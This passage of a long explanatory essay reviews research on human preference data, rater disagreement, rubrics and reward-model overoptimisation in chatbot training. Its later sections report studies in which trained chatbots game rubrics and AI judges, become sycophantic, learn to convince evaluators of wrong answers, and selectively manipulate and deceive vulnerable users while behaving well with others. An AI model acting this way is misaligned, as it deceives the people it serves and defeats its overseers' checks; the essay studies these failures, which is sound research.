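Some of these figures are more reliable than others. The readers agreed 89% of the time on whether a paper treats values as measurable, 86% on preferences versus principles, and 75% on whether a paper defines value. They agreed only 54% of the time on whether a paper assumes value monism or pluralism, little better than the 50% expected from coin tosses. Smart and colleagues put average agreement at around 85%, but the fifteen rows of their own table average about 70%. They also report that 29 of the 94 papers give the number of raters, and that 77% of the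 papers with human raters do not. These figures conflict, because if 29 papers were the remaining 23%, there would be about 126 papers with human raters, which is more than 94.

The result also depends on the four starting papers, which all use data on human preferences, so papers that cite them are likely to do the same. The 82% therefore describes the branch of alignment research that grew out of RLHF better than it describes the whole field. The sample also ends in 2024, so it misses most of the recent work on rubrics and on disagreement between raters.

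Smart and colleagues conclude that anyone who optimises for preferences must believe, among other things, that values are individual, static and monist. This conclusion goes beyond their data and is too strong, since a pluralist can rank options too. Some researchers also make no claim about human values in general. InstructGPT's developers, for example, wrote that they had aligned their model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and themselves. Smart and colleagues are more convincing on the narrower point that a reader can't judge whether preferences were a good proxy for the quality researchers wanted if their paper doesn't define that quality.

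### What developers tell raters to reward

InstructGPT's raters worked to OpenAI's standard. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) treats the project as a case of "extension", in which raters apply the designers' own judgement to more examples. The developers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the raters' instructions and settled unclear cases in a shared chat room. When hiring, they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time, and they also graded applicants' answers to sensitive prompts.

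OpenAI also changed its instructions during the project. Raters were told to put helpfulness to the user first when they compared answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. If a user asked for an essay defending a false claim about vaccines, the same rater could pick a fluent essay under the training instructions and a polite correction under the evaluation instructions, even if her opinion of both answers stayed the same.

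Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic gave looser instructions for their helpful and harmless data, also published in 2022, and mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. In some conversations, raters picked the more helpful answer. In others, they tried to provoke the chatbot into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer, which the developers then treated as the worse one. These opposite questions explain the conflicting scores that Siththaranjan and colleagues found for harmful answers.

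More recent guidelines give raters less discretion. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test of how well reward models judge legal answers, annotators with legal knowledge first write a rubric for each question, based on a reference answer. Fixed rules score the answers to questions with a checkable result, such as predicting a criminal sentence, and a commercial language model applies the rubric to the rest. The developers then pair answers whose scores clearly differ, and keep a pair only if an annotator checks it against the rubric and agrees that the higher-scoring answer is better. This makes the judgements easier to audit, but a lawyer who thinks the rubric omits something important has little chance to affect the data.

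AI judges can work from the same instructions as human raters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, gives its AI judges the guideline written for its human raters. It removes the sentences about using language models and, for some judges, those about web search, and adds up to eight example comparisons. If the guideline favours one kind of answer, replacing the human raters with a model will preserve that leaning.

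Companies rarely publish their guidelines for raters. Futurism describes a leaked set from Surge AI, a company that hires contractors to help train models such as Anthropic's Claude. The guidelines, last updated in July 2024, cover medical advice, sexual content, hate speech and violence. A contractor who follows them applies the company's position on these subjects, regardless of her own view.

A developer can also give raters no standard. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, left out any guideline on what makes an answer good because they wanted to record differences between people. This brings the choices closer to what raters themselves want, but one rater may be scoring accuracy while another scores warmth, and both scores go into the same column.

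### How often raters disagree

InstructGPT's raters, whom OpenAI had selected partly for agreeing with its researchers, agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. That rate would correspond to a split of about 84 to 16 if every pair of answers divided the raters in the same proportions. Bai and colleagues, who did not select raters for agreement with researchers, agreed with theirs only about 63% of the time.

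Such figures require several people to judge the same answers, which doesn't happen in many datasets. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compare Anthropic's data and PRISM with Community Alignment, a dataset they collected at Meta.

| | Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
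| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

When only one rater judges each prompt, a developer who sees a surprising choice can't tell whether the rater made a mistake or whether half the population would have chosen the same.

PRISM studies disagreement by recording who each rater is. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 chatbots. Participants chose the subjects, but some conversations had to be about their values or a controversial subject. Up to four chatbots answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a number from 1 to 100, which participants did not see.

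The ranking of the chatbots depended on which participants the researchers counted. Among those in the US, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places from its overall rank. One of Meta's Llama models fell seven places in Asia, and a model from the French company Mistral rose seven in Africa. The ranking also varied by subject. Zephyr, a small open model, did well on controversial topics but poorly in unguided conversations, and Claude 2 did the reverse. Rankings from small samples were unreliable. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 people at random, almost any of the ten best chatbots could come first.

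In simulations with the US data, letting 100 white participants choose the chatbot led to higher average satisfaction across the whole population than letting a representative sample of 100 choose it, but it left non-white participants worse off. A developer therefore has to decide whose satisfaction the sample should serve before judging which sample is better.

No chatbot satisfied most people. The best choice for the US sample would be a participant's favourite of four only 45% of the time, compared with 25% for a chatbot picked at random. Kirk and colleagues infer that no single model is likely to satisfy everyone in a population. That is probably true, but the 45% figure overstates how far people's values differ, because participants asked different questions and one person may prefer different chatbots for recipes and for religion. Groups of participants who happened to ask the same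 thing provide better evidence, and they still differed in which answers they preferred. In one such group, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked some version of "Does God exist?"

### Answers that raters never see

Raters can only choose among the answers in front of them. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues first surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts with four answers each. Two reflected opposite values, one was balanced, and one was the default from Meta's Llama 3.3. The main analysis covers two scales of values from international surveys, one running from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from concern with physical and economic security to self-expression.

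In every country, people's choices centred on the balanced answers but spread widely in all directions. The researchers then asked 21 language models the same questions. In English, nearly all the models' answers fell on the secular and self-expressive side, which matched only 41% of people's scores. That figure may understate how content people are with current chatbots, because the main analysis excludes every case where someone picked Llama's default answer.

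The narrow range matters because developers usually have models write the answers that raters compare. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers from a model in the usual way, on average 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer. A rater who thinks the woman in the quarrel should ask a family elder to mediate can't choose that advice if none of the answers include it. Asking the model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the share to 60%.

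This change also affected what a chatbot could learn. Zhang and colleagues tried to train chatbots towards each end of both scales, using different sets of answers to the PRISM prompts. With answers sampled in the usual way, the fine-tuned chatbots beat the original about as often as chance would predict, even when the answers came from 21 different models. With deliberately varied answers, they won about 70–90% of the time. An AI judge both labelled the training data and graded the results, so the win rates don't measure how people would react. They still support the claim that a preference signal can miss a common value because raters had no way to express it.

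### Noise or a stable difference

Some developers discard the examples on which raters disagree. *Omni-Reward* (2025) introduces a benchmark for reward models that judge text, images and other media. Three computer science students labeled each example. The developers discarded 23% of the examples because the students' criteria were invalid, then 15% because their preferences conflicted. The remaining examples have a clear right answer, so a high score on them doesn't show how a reward model handles cases that divided three people with similar training.

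There are good reasons to distrust some of the raters' choices. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue, expertise, culture and interface design among the things that alter raters' judgements. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many responses are not preferences at all. People asked about something they have never considered often make up an answer on the spot, and they may interpret the same question differently. In two datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency pushed the ratings in a particular direction, so the errors did not largely cancel out as random ones would. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

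Removing inconsistent raters is also a choice about whose views count. Indifferent raters contradict themselves most, so filtering for consistency gives more weight to people who feel strongly, whether because they need to hear about the Pell Grant or because they have a fixed objection to sex education.

One fair test of whether disagreement is stable is whether a person's earlier judgements predict her later ones better than other people's judgements do. Blair, Larson and Law (2025) made this comparison in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, with 21 participants at the University of Waterloo in Canada. The participants watched a simulated agent gather apples on a grid divided into orchards with different owners, and judged whether it behaved respectfully. A small neural network trained on 30 of one person's judgements predicted that person's other judgements with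 59% accuracy (guessing would give 50%). A network trained on everyone's judgements reached only 48%, despite having 21 times as much data. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what respect means. Across the group, Blair and colleagues counted twelve features that people used to decide, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, and only one pair of participants relied on the same set.

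But nine participants who judged dilemmas for self-driving cars agreed more. The pooled network scored 77% and the personal ones 79%, so pooling lowered the score only slightly. How much a single score misrepresents people seems to depend on the question, and a developer could measure this by running the same comparison on a sample of prompts.

Disagreement also persists when people talk to one another. OpenAI funded several teams to gather public input. It reports that in every session one of these teams ran, a small group held that AI assistants should never refuse certain questions, and the majority voted against them.

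### Reward models and the look of an answer

Raters also react to features that have little to do with content. In PRISM, participants gave higher scores to longer answers and to answers that ended with a question, and lower scores to refusals. Together, the features Kirk and colleagues tested explained only 6% of the variation in scores, but the researchers had told the chatbots to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, which limited how much length could affect scores.

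Reward models can depend heavily on style. *RM-Bench* (Liu et al., 2024) tested nearly 40 of them on about 1,300 prompts, each with a correct answer and a subtly wrong one. Each answer came in a short plain version, a longer one, and a longer one with headings and lists. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, the best reward model overall picked the correct answer only 46.6% of the time, which is below chance. When the correct answer had the more elaborate style, it picked correctly 89% of the time.

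Political leaning is harder to audit because there is often no agreed right answer. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Suyash Fulay and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, each pair on the same subject. Several open reward models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average, as did reward models they trained only to prefer true statements to false ones. A language model wrote the pairs, so some of the gap may come from how well it argued for each side. Still, the result suggests that rewarding only truth may not remove political leaning. Even a small leaning in a reward model can grow when a chatbot is trained hard towards high scores.

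### Writing the standard down

A developer can state the standard instead of inferring it from choices. Anthropic's Constitutional AI does this with a list of principles, and in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) members of the public supplied the principles through an online deliberation platform. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI also says it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. Critics can quote such a commitment back at the company, which they can't do with a reward model's weights.

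Written standards still have to be interpreted. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study in which about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four answers to each of a set of prompts where opinions might differ. GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same answers by applying the Spec. The people and the model agreed about 80% of the time, and disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec, so some of the agreement may reflect what the model had already learned about people's preferences. Running the same model without it would help show how much of the agreement comes from the Spec.

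In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used the same study to build rubrics from people's own criteria. After ranking the answers to a prompt, participants rated possible criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, one criterion was to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to explain the Islamic context. The full rubric keeps both. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria with high ratings, and for this prompt it includes neither.

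Hitzig and colleagues then tested the rubrics with 982 people and 140 prompts. Participants ranked three answers: the original favourite, a version rewritten to fit the rubric, and a version rewritten to be generally better. They preferred the answer with the higher rubric score in a little over 60% of individual comparisons. When the researchers averaged the rankings for each prompt, the rubric scores matched the averaged order for about 75% of the pairs.

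The 75% and 60% figures are consistent if a typical pair split participants about 70 to 30. A rubric that follows the majority on 75% of such pairs will match an individual's choice 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 60% of the time. Even a rubric that always followed the majority would match only 70% of individual choices, because 30% of people would still prefer the other answer. Better rubrics can therefore clarify the majority's standard, but they don't make one score match everyone's preferences.

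Hitzig and colleagues' main results do not include a pooled reward model for comparison, so they don't show whether rubrics predict people's judgments better than ordinary preference training does. The rubrics' clearest advantage is that people can read them and object to them. But the researchers still had to turn the criteria into a number to compare AI outputs. In the full version, they multiplied each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who had rated it. A different root would change how much weight popular criteria get, and the participants' responses don't determine which root is right.

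### Reward models built through conversation

Blair and colleagues also tried to help people work out what they valued before a model learned from them. Their system shows someone a few examples of an agent's behaviour and asks for criticism. A language model then suggests which features the person seems to care about and proposes others to consider. After the person responds, the system asks about the example it finds hardest to classify. The whole conversation becomes the prompt for a language model that judges new behaviour on that person's behalf.

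In the apple study, these personal judges, using only four examples per person, were right 68% of the time on average. A version that collected similar examples and explanations but skipped the reflective dialogue was right 59% of the time, and the pooled network 48%. In the driving study, the personal judges were right 65% of the time, the version without reflection 53%, and the pooled network 77%. The pooled network had far more examples to learn from there, and people agreed enough for other participants' judgements to be useful.

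Several participants said the dialogue had changed their idea of respect, which makes the improvement harder to interpret. Participants labelled the test examples straight after the conversation, so the system may have predicted their labels better partly because it had just suggested which features to think about. A suggestion can clarify what someone already cares about or replace it. To tell these effects apart, researchers could ask participants to judge the examples again weeks later and compare their judgments with those of people who had heard different suggestions.

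## Training experiments in which the score is optimised hard

A score can match people's judgement of ordinary answers and still go wrong when training pushes a chatbot towards the highest-scoring answers. This is an instance of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces this wording to 1996 and the main ideas to papers by Donald Campbell in 1969 and Charles Goodhart in 1975.

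### What happens to a quality the score leaves out

Suppose a chatbot has 10 points to divide between the correctness of an answer, c, and its pleasantness, p. The answer's true value is √(c·p), so a good answer needs both, but the score counts only p. The chatbot starts with p = 2 and c = 8, which gives a true value of 4. Training moves it to p = 5 and c = 5, which raises the true value to 5. Because the score and the true value have risen together, a developer who checked now would conclude that pleasantness is a good proxy. With further training, p reaches 8 and the true value falls back to 4. When p reaches 10, the answer is entirely wrong and its true value is 0.

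Training reduces correctness only because that is the remaining way to raise the score, which does not itself penalise correctness. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this result. In its model, people care about several qualities and are better off with more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The proxy omits at least one quality and rises with each one it counts, and the system maximises the proxy. If the world then settles into a fixed state, every omitted quality ends at its minimum, because the system could otherwise reduce it further and use the freed resources to raise a quality the proxy counts.

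A second theorem gives conditions under which true value eventually falls below any given level. For every level of value, the achievable states that reach it must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, any big enough change must be either impossible or bad, as tends to happen when each quality has diminishing returns. At least one omitted quality must also be able to fall far enough. In the budget example, value can't fall below 0 because correctness can't, but a chatbot that gives the wrong dose of a medicine can do much worse than an unhelpful one.

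Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a recommender system that must trade off advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value eventually falls below its starting level, whichever two of these the proxy counts.

The theorems describe where optimisation ends, but not how soon the harm begins. They also assume a fixed resource limit, whereas a more capable chatbot in effect has a higher one. With 20 points instead of 10, it could raise p from 2 to 12 and keep c at 8, for a value of about 9.8. Better models can therefore hide the effect for a while, because correctness need not fall as long as the extra capability is enough to produce the extra charm.

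Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The system could keep the omitted qualities at their current levels, which is difficult when nobody has listed them. Or people could keep revising the proxy so that it counts the qualities that matter most at the time. When p = 2 and c = 8, a little more pleasantness is worth four times as much as a little more correctness, so a proxy that counts pleasantness is reasonable. At p = 5 the two are worth the same, and a developer should stop or change the proxy. The proof that such revisions help assumes that the system wastes nothing and changes slowly compared with how often people review it. The developer must also know how much correctness is worth relative to pleasantness, which is the kind of judgement that collecting people's reactions was supposed to replace.

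### How reward models fail under pressure

Researchers had often seen training exploit a reward model, but collecting enough human judgements to measure this carefully would have been too expensive. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. Finally, they optimised chatbots against the smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

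Gao and colleagues optimised the score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the chatbot itself to earn higher scores. For both, they measured how far the optimised chatbot had moved from the starting one as d = √KL, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For best-of-n, KL equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives d ≈ 2.4.

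As d grew, the gold score first rose and then fell. These curves fitted the results well:

best-of-n: gain in gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gain in gold score = d(a − b·log d)

Here a sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and b sets how strongly it turns down. Gao and colleagues call these coefficients α and β, but their β is unrelated to the strength of optimisation in training. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

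Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.2. The best-of-n gain then peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which means picking the best of about 1,400 answers. The gain falls to zero at d = 5, but reaching that point would take about 200 billion answers. Reinforcement learning can reach much larger values of d because each step starts from the chatbot that the previous step produced. It also needs a larger d to achieve the same gain, so d is not a fair basis for comparing the two methods.

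Larger reward models had a smaller b, so a chatbot could be optimised harder against them before the gold score fell. Training the reward models on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 they did little better than chance. The size of the chatbot mattered less. One with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance.

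Random error in the reward model can't explain why the gold score falls. If a proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are bell-shaped and equally spread out, selecting for the proxy raises quality on average by half as much as it raises the proxy score, and never lowers it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers may be better among those that raters compared, so the reward model learns to favour length. Training then produces answers longer than any the raters saw, and the extra length stops improving them.

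Over-optimisation also occurs in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's reinforcement-learning curve also fits direct preference optimisation and similar methods. Its measure of true quality was how often GPT-4 preferred the chatbot's answers to existing human ones. Correcting for length during training did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

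Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* to test how much additional data helps. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the labels. In a simplified mathematical model, they proved that the achievable gain grows roughly like √min(log M, KL), where M is the number of comparisons and KL measures how far the chatbot has moved from its starting point. A developer should therefore let KL grow as fast as log M, since moving the chatbot less wastes data and moving it more risks over-optimisation.

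A curve based on √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain for the smallest reward model, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, though √log M had a clearer advantage for the larger reward models. Under either curve, returns diminish quickly. If the √log M curve continued to hold, increasing from 300,000 to about 1.2 billion comparisons would bring the same improvement as increasing from 600 to 300,000. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and reweighted sampled answers by e^(βr) rather than training a chatbot, so the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

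### Penalties, fresh labels and several judges

The simplest protection is to stop training before the gold score peaks. Gao and colleagues found that the usual penalty on distance from the starting model worked like stopping early. At any given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score about the same. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

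Fresh labels look more promising. A developer can train for a while, collect comparisons of the new chatbot's answers, fit a new reward model and continue. If a and b stay the same in each round and the distances add up, Gao's formula implies that k rounds raise the final gain by b·d·log k. With a = 1 again, b = 0.2 and d = 10, four rounds instead of one would add about 2.8 to a gain of 5.4. Gao and colleagues derived this formula but did not test it, and it can't hold for every k, since the gains would grow without limit as the rounds got shorter. It also leaves a unchanged, so new labels of the same kind would not recover what is lost to noise. They also would not help if raters consistently preferred comforting answers to correct ones.

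Another option is to average several reward models' scores or take the lowest, so that an answer has to satisfy all of the models. This works best when the models make different mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that groups of reward models with different pretraining hold up better than groups that differ only in their fine-tuning. But even the more varied groups share some failures. For example, averaging doesn't remove a bias towards long answers if every model in the group has it.

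Chatbots can also learn to exploit rubrics during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites recent experiments in which chatbots satisfied a rubric's literal wording while the overall quality of their answers fell, and others in which they exploited biases of the AI judge. For example, a chatbot trained on the rubric that asks for five museum artifacts and stimulating language could list any five objects and call each of them astonishing. One countermeasure, rubric dropout, leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the rubric keeps changing. *RubricArmor* proposes repairing a rubric's defects before training begins. Both can make a rubric harder to game, but dropout cannot add missing criteria.

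### When agreement earns a higher score

Gao's experiments cannot show whether human raters reward the wrong thing, because the gold model defines quality. Studies of sycophancy can show this, at least when a question has a known answer. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed Anthropic's helpfulness data by describing each pair of answers with 23 features, including whether an answer matches the user's beliefs. A simple statistical model using these features correctly predicted 71.3% of raters' choices on new pairs, almost as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Other things being equal, raters favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs.

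Users are often right, so a preference for answers that agree with them is not always a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) checks whether the user's claim is valid in three preference datasets. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but many pairs were tied, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training turns such a preference into more sycophancy. When a user states something false, gentle training makes agreement more common if the starting chatbot's agreeing answers score higher on average than its correcting answers. Suppose the chatbot agrees 20% of the time and every agreeing answer scores 1 point more. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^β, where β is the strength of optimisation, so agreement rises to about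 40% with β = 1 and 83% with β = 3. If the chatbot never agreed before training, agreement would stay at 0%.

Average scores can mislead when training is stronger. Suppose the chatbot starts by agreeing half the time and every correction scores 1. Nine in ten agreeing answers score 0, but the tenth is charming enough to score 4. Corrections score higher on average, and with β = 0.25 agreement falls slightly, to 48%. With stronger training (β = 1), the rare charming answers raise agreement to 70%. A developer who tested the reward model only on typical answers would expect training to reduce sycophancy.

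Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by taking factual questions with known answers and adding a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, they had a chatbot write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large samples made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

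They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing it. In the 20% example, the penalty would be 1 point, which cancels the advantage and leaves agreement at 20%. They prove that this correction changes the trained chatbot as little as possible, but they did not train a chatbot with it. The penalty also applies only when the user is wrong, so someone has to identify the false claims and detect agreement reliably. Training with the penalty may also produce forms of agreement that the detector misses.

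Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy comes from preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training for three kinds of sycophancy: giving up a correct answer when challenged, siding with the user's opinions, and flattering the user in personal advice. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Much of the sycophancy was present before preference training. One model sided with users' opinions 71.4% of the time before post-training and 91.8% after training to imitate example conversations, and preference training did not change that rate.

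These results fit Shapira's condition, which allows preference training to increase or reduce sycophancy. They count against the idea that raters' choices are the main source of sycophancy, at least in these models, which have only 3 to 8 billion parameters. However, preference training made one of the three models, OLMo 3, more sycophantic on all three measures. Its rate of siding with users' opinions then rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during a later training stage that rewarded answers a program could check. A developer who rewards correct answers to checkable questions may still get a chatbot that flatters people elsewhere.

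Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that sycophancy covers two behaviours with different origins. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of models from five families. Even before post-training, every model moved towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and more so when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But the models rarely gave up a correct answer when the user merely said "I don't think that's right" until after post-training, when all of them showed this behaviour.

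Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that untuned models abandoned correct answers 59–78% of the time. Their challenges escalated to include justifications and citations, and the models replied in free text. Yao and colleagues used a bare objection, and their models replied by choosing a letter. The two tests probably measure different things, so neither shows how an untuned model responds to pressure in general.

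### Answers that win approval without being right

A chatbot can also learn to make its mistakes convincing. In an early sign of this problem, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares chatbots trained on an imperfect reward with chatbots rewarded only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test.

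Chatbots trained on the imperfect reward learned to persuade human evaluators even when their answers were wrong. Training on correctness alone had fewer side effects and made the chatbots more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. When the chatbots answered questions, their explanations were often so unconvincing that evaluators marked themselves unsure. This is like moving to c = 10 and p = 0 in the budget example, where the answer is right but of little use to a person who has no reason to believe it.

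Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on simulated users' reactions, such as thumbs-up. The chatbots reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who responded well to these tactics. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbots learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

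This kind of harm is hard to see in the average rating, because a chatbot can answer each user differently. Suppose manipulation raises the share of vulnerable users who give a thumbs-up from 50% to 100%. If they are 2% of all users, the overall rate rises by 1 percentage point, and the other 98% notice nothing. A developer would see a small improvement and no complaints. However, the simulation included vulnerable users by design, so the experiment shows that training can find such users if they exist, but not how common they are.

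### Competing for a simulated audience

Competition is another reason to keep optimising. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for Amazon products, statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 characters, who each chose the message they preferred from two on the same subject. The researchers then trained each model on the messages most of the audience preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments on both messages.

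The trained models usually won more often than the untrained ones. With the second version of the training, Qwen won 57.5% of comparisons on social media but only 50.5% in sales, while Llama won 55.9% in sales. The researchers then used GPT-4o to check the messages for several kinds of harm. The table gives the share of messages with each kind of harm before training and after the second version.

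| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in social media posts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

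Harm increased in nine of the ten cases, although El and Zou had told the models to remain truthful. But the headline 188.6% rise in social media disinformation is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79%, while Llama's rate fell by more than a quarter as its engagement rose. The abstract also pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in vote share with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation. Some of the changes are small in absolute terms. If each of the 1,024 test products had one pitch, the number of Qwen's pitches containing misrepresentation would have risen from about 9 to 13.

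Human participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. So the gain in persuasion carried over from the simulated audience to people, at least in sales. All these gains are relative to an untrained model. If both candidates in an election used trained models, their advantages would tend to cancel out, but voters would still get the extra disinformation.

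In the second version of the training, the audience's comments gave reasons, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences lack, yet on average the harms were similar with and without the comments. A voter's explanation of why a false claim stirred her gives more information than her vote, but it is still evidence of what stirs her. The harms here seem to come more from the kind of reaction the developer chose to collect than from reducing that reaction to a single number.

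### Choosing a second standard

A researcher needs another measure of quality to show that a score has diverged from it. Gao and Aouad each use a larger reward model, the gold model, for this. Their curves show how a small model's scores depart from the gold model's as optimisation increases, but not whether the gold model judged quality correctly. If it gave high scores to flattery, the chatbot at the top of the curve might simply be the most flattering one. Gao and colleagues say that their experiments do not capture this second gap, between the labels and what people want.

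Answer keys and program tests are better evidence because they do not depend on anyone's taste, but they exist only for some questions. There is no key for deciding which answer the woman who quarrelled with her sister should get. GPT-4o can judge a wider range of outputs, but its instructions can be as contestable as the original score. For example, El and Zou count populist rhetoric as a harm, which a populist candidate would dispute.

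Developers can reply that a proxy only has to be useful over the range where they use it. In the budget example, a developer could stop anywhere between p = 2 and p = 8 and leave users at least as well off as before. Early stopping and penalties keep the chatbot within such a range, and fresh labels may extend it. This is a good defence of using scores with care. A small set of careful judgements, kept out of training, may be enough for a developer to decide when to stop.

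But those judgements have to measure the right thing. If the true value of an answer were c alone, every step from p = 2 would make the chatbot worse, and the developer should never have started training. If it were c + p, the value would stay at 10 throughout, and there would be no over-optimisation. The training run and the scores would be identical in each case, so the developer can't tell from the score when to stop.

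## Experiments on what people choose, enjoy and later endorse

A developer who can't tell from the score when to stop training could measure how the chatbot's users feel during a conversation and whether they still think weeks later that the answer was good. Psychologists have compared measures like these with people's choices for decades, and the results often conflict.

### Choosing more discomfort

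*Back to Bentham* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight someone gives an outcome when making a decision. Experienced utility is how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome is to live through, which is what Bentham meant by the word. A preference signal reflects decision utility, while a hedonic measure is meant to capture experienced utility. People can report an experience while it lasts (instant utility) or look back on it afterwards (remembered utility), and the two reports can conflict.

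In one experiment, people held a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same but kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which is still unpleasant. The long trial contained all the discomfort of the short one plus some extra, but about 65% of people chose the long one when asked which they would rather repeat. Experiments with unpleasant noise gave the same result.

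The usual explanation is that people judge a past episode mainly by its worst moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasted, which psychologists call duration neglect.

A rating at the end of a conversation is also a report from memory. Suppose a man spends ten minutes trying to cancel a subscription through a chatbot, then gives up. At 4 units of annoyance a minute, his total is 40. If the chatbot then adds five minutes of friendly apologies, at 1 unit a minute, the total rises to 45. But if he judges each conversation by the average of its worst and last moments, he scores the first 4 for annoyance and the second 2.5. A chatbot trained on his ratings could learn to add the apologies without making the first ten minutes any less annoying.

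The effect of a better ending may be weaker for chatbots than for cold water, because people usually want something from a conversation besides comfort. For example, a man who wanted to cancel his subscription but still has it may give the chatbot one star even if it says goodbye nicely.

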